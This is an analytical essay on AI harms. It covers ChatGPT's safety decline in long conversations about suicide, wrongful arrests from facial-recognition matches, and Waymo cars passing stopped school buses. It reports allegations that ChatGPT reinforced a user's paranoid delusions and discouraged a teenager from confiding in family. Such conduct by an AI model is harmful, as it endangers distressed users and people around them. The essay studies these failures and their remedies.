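The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent is still 0.15%, that is about 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

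OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its models handled badly, so the compliance figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The tests are useful for comparing versions, but some of the improvement may be specific to the failures OpenAI had already found. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. Their ratings provide some check on the automated grading, although experts who rated the same response agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

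OpenAI built a separate set of tests for long conversations, using realistic scenarios that were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable, which suggests that developers can reduce the decline.

Seven months later, harder tests showed that there was still plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes to how ChatGPT handles risks that become clear only gradually. In long conversations, its "safe-response performance" improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels. If the 50% is a relative increase in the rate of safe responses, the earlier version responded safely in at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm tests, since the new version's rate cannot exceed 100%.

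That does not contradict the 95%, because the tests were different, but it shows how much a reliability figure depends on which long conversations a company chooses. OpenAI designed all these tests and was defending lawsuits over the same behaviour when it published the results, so outside researchers should repeat them with their own conversations.

### Who has the longest conversations

A chatbot's average error rate is a poor measure of the risk to its heaviest users. Suppose that in one week 990 people each get 10 replies with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 10 people each get 500 replies with a failure rate of 1%. The 10 heavy users would get about 50 of the roughly 60 bad replies, an average of five each, while only about 1 in 100 of the others would get any. The average failure rate across all replies would still be 0.4%, which may look tolerable.

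Some heavy chatbot users are lonely, cannot sleep or have stopped talking to anyone else, and a person in crisis has more reason than most to keep a conversation going. When safeguards weaken in long conversations, the risk of a bad reply is therefore highest for the people it could hurt most. They may also be the least able to recognize a bad reply, especially if the chatbot has been agreeing with them for weeks.

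Many of the people in the lawsuits were young. Charbel Habib, who is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count suggests how one theme can come to dominate a conversation, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused Mathias's death.

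The harm can also reach people who never used the chatbot. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself, according to Fortune (2025). Adams could not have accepted the risk, detected the bad answers or ended the conversation. The son's estate has also sued, and in April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the parallel state lawsuit was not a reason to dismiss the estate's case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

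### Distressed users who get good answers

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space to work through their feelings and guide them to friends, family or a professional, and its test results offer some support for this. If ChatGPT did only as well with the 1.8 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent as it did on the difficult tests, about 1.6 million would get a response that met OpenAI's standard in a single exchange. Some of them might have told nobody else, or might have had nobody else to talk to at that hour.

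On the same assumption, about 160,000 would get a response that fell short. Most real conversations are probably easier than the tests, which would reduce that number, but many people have more than one exchange, which would increase it. The tests grade what the chatbot wrote and don't follow what happened to the person, so they are evidence that most distressed users get reasonable advice, but not that those users feel better or find help.

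### What each remedy costs other users

The simplest remedy is to detect distress and respond more carefully. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which takes longer to answer but applies safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

Because few users are at risk of suicide, many false positives are unavoidable. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at risk. A detector that catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people who are at risk and about 10,000 who are not, so only about 12% of its alarms will be correct. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

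A slower, more cautious reply does the other 88% little harm. A refusal does more, for example to a novelist whose character is suicidal or a nurse with a question about overdoses. If Raine did disguise his intentions, as OpenAI says, a detector strict enough to stop him would also have stopped some people who were telling the truth.

Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence than a single one. If the detector checked each flagged person a second time, and its errors on the two checks were independent, it would flag about 1,215 people at risk and only 100 others. Real errors are not independent, since the novelist may set off the detector every day. Still, a long history gives a monitoring program more evidence, even as it weakens the chatbot's own safeguards. A company could respond gently to the first alarm and do more after the tenth.

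OpenAI now carries some of this history from one chat to the next. Its 2026 update introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. But the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A person who was never at risk could get guarded answers because of a summary they didn't know about. OpenAI also has to keep a record of some of the most private things people tell a chatbot, though it says it keeps the summaries only for a limited time.

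A human reviewer can bring judgment that the model may lack, but human review is expensive. At ChatGPT's size, the detector in the example would flag about 13.6 million people a week. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 57,000 full-time reviewers. Human review therefore has to be limited to the most serious or persistent cases. In August 2025, OpenAI had people review conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and it sometimes referred these to the police. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer cases of self-harm. That choice is defensible because an unexpected police visit can make a crisis worse, and the fear of one could stop people from confiding at all.

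Alerting someone the user knows is a middle course. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who gets a notification when the user may need support. Parents who use ChatGPT's parental controls already get such alerts about their teenagers. Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them, so an alert might have mattered more than another mention of a crisis line. But a false alarm would reveal something private to a parent for no good reason, and for some teenagers the danger comes from home. The adult feature also can't help people who have nobody to name.

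Ending or resetting a conversation addresses the decline most directly because it removes the accumulated text. The Raine family alleges that, before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI removed a rule that ended conversations about self-harm. But ending the chat can feel like a rejection to a user in crisis, who can also just open another. A reset removes the warning signs along with the harmful pattern, unless something like a safety summary preserves them. A fixed limit for everyone would also make people who use long conversations for a book or a programming project lose the context of their work. ChatGPT's suggestions to take a break during long sessions barely disrupt that work, but anyone can ignore them.

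Age limits protect minors, who have a strong claim to protection, but they leave out most of the people in the early death cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages in the five wrongful-death claims covered by the plaintiffs' motion as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. To enforce a limit, a company must either estimate users' ages, which would restrict some adults by mistake, or ask everyone for proof of age. Requiring proof would deter some adults who will discuss suicidal thoughts only anonymously.

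## Arrests of the wrong person after a face search

On 8 January 2026 police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton and arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Choudhury had not used the software that led police to him, and nobody had asked him whether he accepted the risk.

### From the search to the release

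Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* draws on police documents and the account of Choudhury, the man arrested. Thames Valley Police had footage of a man suspected of a £3,000 burglary and searched for his face in a national database of police photographs. The search returned Choudhury's photograph, and officers compared it with the footage and decided that they showed the same man.

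When police came to the door, Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but they took him into custody. He has a beard, and he thought the man in the footage looked about 18, with lighter skin and a bigger nose. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect. Police released him at 2 a.m., after nearly ten hours.

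Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould (2026), lists other warning signs. Choudhury lived 100 miles from the burglary and had no convictions, and the photograph was more than four years old.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denies that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers made their own visual assessment. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

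The officers' assessment was a weak check because the software had already picked Choudhury out of millions of people for his resemblance to the suspect. Automation bias also makes people more likely to accept a suggestion from software.

### What a face search returns

Face search software turns the face in a photograph into a list of numbers. Developers train it so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. The software compares the list for a new photograph with the list for every photograph in a gallery, scores each pair for similarity, and returns the people whose scores are above a threshold. These people look like the person in the new photograph, but that person may not be in the gallery.

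The UK gallery holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

Very large galleries produce false matches even when the software is very accurate. Suppose a gallery holds 10 million people, and the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. Each search then returns about 10 innocent people. If the culprit is in the gallery half the time, and the search then finds them 99% of the time, it returns 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 culprits on average. The share of returned people who are the culprit is

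0.495 / (0.495 + 10) ≈ 5%.

The person at the top of the list is more likely to be the culprit than the others, because the culprit usually gets the highest score if they are in the gallery. But even with a good photograph, an officer in this example who arrested the top match after every search would arrest an innocent person about half the time.

A higher threshold makes the people returned by a search much more likely to be culprits, but it also misses more culprits. Suppose it cuts the false match rate to one in 100 million and the chance of finding a culprit who is in the gallery from 99% to 92%. Each search then returns an average of 0.1 innocent people and 0.46 culprits, so about 82% of the people returned are culprits.

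### Where UK police set the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off in the software UK police use, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. It ran 3,513 searches with another picture of the volunteer in the gallery and 3,914 without one.

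| Threshold | Right person missed, if in the gallery | Somebody wrong returned, if the right person is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes most of the false matches and loses less than one percentage point of the correct ones. Raising it further to 0.90 removes the remaining false matches but loses another seven percentage points of the correct ones.

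Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and police chiefs refused to say which threshold police use. But the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the search returns the right person more than 99% of the time if they are in the gallery. In the table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate.

The national gallery is also about 105 times as large as the test gallery. If the rate of false matches per photograph were the same, a search at 0.80 would return about three wrong people on average.

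Police briefly used a higher threshold. In September 2024 they learned from an earlier review by the laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

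At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed possible matches from about 10,500 of them. If police photographs were as clear as the test photographs, nearly all of those leads would have been false, since even a threshold of 0.90 removes only about 8% of correct matches. But real camera images are often worse, which lowers the scores of correct matches too, so police may have lost many good leads. They could have followed up a sample of the removed leads to see how many were correct.

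### Differences by sex, age and ethnicity

When the person searched for was not in the gallery, the laboratory found false matches in 3.8% of searches for women and 1.5% of searches for men at a threshold of 0.80. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. The table shows the results by ethnicity and sex, and how often the search missed the right person at a threshold of 0.90.

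| Person searched for | False match at 0.80 | Right person missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |

A false match harms the innocent person in the gallery, who usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for. Choudhury, an Asian man in his twenties, was therefore in two of the groups most at risk. A missed match harms victims of crime. At the higher threshold of 0.90, nobody in the test got a false match, but the search missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

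The exact ratios are unreliable. The 0.04% rate for white people has an equally large standard error, so it probably comes from one volunteer's photographs. The widely reported claim that Black women get false matches almost 100 times as often as white women is therefore very imprecise, but the difference between white people and the other two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

The test gallery contained equal numbers from each of the six groups, but white men account for about 69% of those groups' arrests in the figures the laboratory cites. Compared with the test gallery, the national gallery therefore probably contains relatively more people who resemble a given white suspect, so the gap may be smaller in real searches.

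Other software has shown similar gaps. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, and found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Most algorithms have shown bias in NIST's tests, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

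UK police were still using version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial recognition software when the company had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its updates have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

### Clear photographs and camera footage

The volunteers' photographs were much better than most pictures of a crime. Some were selfies or outdoor snapshots, and volunteers could wear sunglasses, but the photographers retook any picture that was out of focus. Each face was large, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a security camera may record a small, blurred face from above at night.

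This is a distribution shift, and it makes choosing a threshold harder. A poor picture of the culprit resembles their custody photograph less, so it gets a lower score. If police lower the threshold to find the culprit, the search also returns more strangers. The National Physical Laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the image quality. The 99% success rate it found at a threshold of 0.80 therefore does not apply to security camera footage.

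Police can avoid some wrongful arrests by not searching with bad pictures. But inspectors found that officers had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### Which errors better software can remove

Differences in error rates between groups can shrink a great deal if makers improve the software and police choose a suitable threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) ran the same photographs through software from Idemia, which the Home Office has bought as a replacement. Across a range of thresholds the software made no errors, so there was no gap between groups. Outside that range, gaps returned. For example, at a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of people overall, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men.

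Some people argue that unequal error rates are mathematically unavoidable, citing a theorem that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. She was studying scores that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Let p be the base rate in a group, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of positive results that are correct. These four quantities always satisfy

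FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

If two groups have different base rates and the score's positive results are equally reliable for both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless the score makes no errors.

The theorem allows face search software to have equal error rates for every group, so it does not make the gap unavoidable. The laboratory measured false matches only in searches where the right person was absent from the gallery, and missed matches only in searches where they were present, so neither rate depends on how often culprits are in the gallery. If the error rates were equal, the theorem implies only that matches might be less reliable for some groups. For example, suppose a search finds 99% of culprits who are in the gallery and returns one wrong person in 3% of searches where the culprit is absent. If culprits from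 one group are in the gallery 50% of the time, 97% of that group's matches will be correct. If culprits from another group are there 30% of the time, 93% of that group's matches will be correct.

False matches are harder to eliminate in very large galleries. Idemia's software made no false matches in 3,914 searches of about 180,000 photographs, which amount to roughly 700 million comparisons. Even if all those comparisons were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the false match rate is below about one in 235 million. At that rate, 25,000 monthly searches of 19 million photographs would produce about 2,000 false matches a month, though the true number may be far lower.

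Face recognition has an even clearer limit with identical twins. The test included one pair, and Cognitec's software scored photographs of the two twins as highly as two photographs of the same person. The laboratory left comparisons between the twins out of its false match rates.

A smaller gallery would produce fewer false matches, even with the same software. If police had deleted the photographs of people they never charged, Choudhury's would not have been in the gallery and the search could not have returned it. The inspectors found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

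### The known cases

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, keeps the most complete US count. By June 2026 it knew of 15 people wrongly arrested, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports at least nine documented cases by March. Neither count can be converted to an error rate, because nobody knows how many face searches US police make. Both are minimums, since people do not always learn that a face search led to their arrest.

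The best-known early case is that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after a false match. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, police had obtained the warrant by combining the match with a photo line-up. The ACLU sued on Williams's behalf in 2021, and under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer ask for a warrant based only on a match and a line-up.

Line-ups that include a person picked by face-search software have led to at least seven wrongful arrests, according to Yu and Wessler in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. The software picks that person for their resemblance to the culprit, and the others in the line-up look less like the culprit. Suppose the top match has a 50% chance of being the culprit, and a witness picks the culprit out of a line-up 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked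 raises the chance that the suspect is guilty to 89%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 57%.

In New York in 2025, a facial recognition search returned Trevis Williams as a possible match for a man who had exposed himself to a woman. The result was labelled as not grounds for arrest, but police put Williams's photograph in a line-up and the woman chose it, according to *Police Arrest Impossible Suspect After Facial Recognition Blunder* (PetaPixel, 2025). He spent two days in jail, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, according to *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny* (Cranmore, 2025).

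Other errors arise when one organisation passes a match to another. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that police in a neighbouring city had searched with the photograph on a suspect's fake identity card. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also used the surveillance pictures. Better software would not have prevented this mistake, because the software may have matched the card correctly and the person carrying a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. Lipps is now suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

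Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler report that a bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her, so those police had no way of knowing how weak the evidence was.

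### Solved crimes and the rules on arrests

Police value face searches because they often have a picture of an offender but no name. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) states that the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. One solved case in the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* led to a sentence of seven years and one month for burglaries, assault and other offences. Searches can also identify missing or dead people. Police would have solved some of these cases without the software, so the totals overstate what it adds, but a victim whose attacker appears only on a doorbell camera may have no other hope of an arrest.

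Police have stronger accuracy figures for live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. But a watchlist is far smaller than the national gallery of 19 million photographs, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate searches of the gallery are.

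Under UK rules, a face match from the national gallery counts as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each review it, and investigators must look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office relies on these rules to protect people from the software's bias.

Police do not always follow the safeguards for face matches. Bot Mutiny reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found some investigators did not know matches were only intelligence. Some did not look for enough other evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the match. These findings show that the safeguards sometimes fail, but not how often this leads to a wrongful arrest.

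Outside oversight was weak as well. Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, but the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of it only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police arrested Choudhury about five weeks after the test results became public. The Home Office now plans new laws and an independent watchdog.

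Yu and Wessler report that more than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using face recognition, and Indiana has passed a law similar to Detroit's rule. Detroit police have made 91% fewer searches since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The ACLU's list includes no one arrested by Detroit police after February 2023. That is encouraging, but there were only three known arrests in the four years before that, so the lack of new ones doesn't prove that the rule works.

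A lawsuit in Kentucky alleges that police broke their own department's policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads. Police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his case against the detective proceed in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects police from such claims. The risk of paying damages gives detectives more reason to check a match than a policy alone does.

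The most useful checks, such as fingerprints, phone records or where the person was that day, do not depend on what the suspect looks like. They take time, and a dangerous suspect might escape or hurt someone in the meantime. But for a £3,000 burglary, Thames Valley Police could have checked Choudhury's work meetings before sending anyone to his home.

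## Driverless cars and rare road situations

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but during the 2025–26 school year they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The children crossing to those buses had no say over Waymo's software, just as Choudhury had no say over the software the police used.

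### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off, drivers must stop and wait. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the length of the other side, past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened its investigation. NHTSA had learned of it from a media report and thought there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

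Waymo explained the cause that December in a filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo found the fault in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

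The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses pick up and drop off students, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service. It agreed to a formal recall, which put the fix it had already installed on the public record.

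The cars continued to pass school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January in Austin. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus. The recalled software does not seem to explain this failure, since the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. The board is still investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause.

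On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and it is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

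Even if the fix had done nothing, well over half of the incidents would have come after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. About nine months of school followed the fix before NHTSA opened its inquiry, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate per mile, and NHTSA had counted incidents until November, about 90% of the incidents would have come after the fix. A share well below that would mean that the fix helped but did not fully solve the problem.

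### Floods, and why rare situations keep causing failures

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in 2026 over a problem with flooded roads. NHTSA warned that on faster roads a car might slow down and then drive into standing water, where it could lose control. By 20 April, Waymo had restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In another recall that year, NHTSA said Waymo's cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could fix the problem.

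A car may drive for years without meeting a particular odd situation, but there are many kinds of odd situation. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each comes up once in 100 million miles on average. A car would then meet an odd situation about every 10,000 miles. In 50 million miles of testing, a company would meet about 5,000 of them, but about 61% of the kinds would never come up. A fleet driving four million miles a week would then meet about 240 situations a week of kinds that never came up in testing. Fixing the software to handle one more kind would help only about once every 25 weeks.

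Rare road situations resemble the birthdays that appear once or never in a chatbot's training text, except that road situations often follow patterns and birthdays do not. Software that yields properly to an ambulance will probably yield to a fire engine. Waymo's cars must generalise this way often, or they would crash much more. But fixing how a car responds to school buses does not help it handle deep water.

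Developers can also stage rare situations on a test track or in a simulator, but only the ones they think of. A stopped school bus is an obvious one, since every learner driver in the US has to know the rule. It was harder to foresee that a sensible instruction not to block buses, which had caused no such trouble before, would combine badly with a new method of prediction. Waymo says it evaluates every new release before using it, so its tests must have missed this combination. Developers can remove a fault of this kind once someone finds it, so the remaining risk comes from faults that nobody has found, including any that the next release introduces.

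### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Testing a car on the road can show that it rarely kills people, but only after a very long distance. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, one can therefore be 95% confident that

r < 3/n.

Human drivers in the US were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

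Measuring the death rate of driverless cars takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were ten times safer, deaths would be rarer and the same estimate would take 88 billion miles.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At four million miles a week, they would have driven about 360 million by early December. This is more than 275 million, but the calculation holds only if nobody died, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. The company says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The figure of 1.09 is also a rough benchmark for city taxis, because it covers all types of road and vehicle,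 including motorcycles and lorries.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo has driven more than enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo can also detect some kinds of deterioration quickly. In four million miles, human drivers would have about 15 crashes that injure someone, and Waymo's cars have about three. If a new release made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo would probably notice within a week or two.

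Deaths are too rare to check a single release this way. A release that stays in use for eight weeks covers about 32 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 9 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. A tighter bound requires counting miles driven with earlier software and assuming that the new release is no worse. For example, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles can't be used to detect any fault introduced in August.

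Crash counts missed the school-bus fault because no car hit anyone. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or one for every 1.2 million miles. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded a total of 25 illegal passes. If none of these caused a collision, the same formula gives an upper bound of 3/25, or 12%, for the chance of a collision per pass. The lack of injuries so far is therefore poor evidence that passing a school bus is safe.

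### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The table covers the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The figures in the first three rows are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
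| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |

The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human figures from police records for the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

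Waymo has an interest in these results, so an independent study is valuable. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

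Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven relatively few miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars also hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did.

Critics point out that Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a driver during the institute's study, and that they often travel empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cars also use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo responds convincingly to the point about empty cars that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars also can't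 explain the drop in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the results do not show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Even the institute had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied.

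### The case for using cars that still have faults

If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, keeping these cars off the road until they are perfect will leave more people injured. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, makes this argument in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*. The association's chief executive complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers.

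By Waymo's figures, a week without its service would mean about 12 more crashes with an injury, and about 0.8 more with a serious injury or death, if human drivers covered the same miles. The increase would be smaller if some passengers walked or took a bus instead.

Early use may also make later cars safer, because companies learn from the faults it reveals. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for weighing small short-term risks against larger gains later. Waymo cites RAND's finding that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That finding depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars improve and how many people use them.

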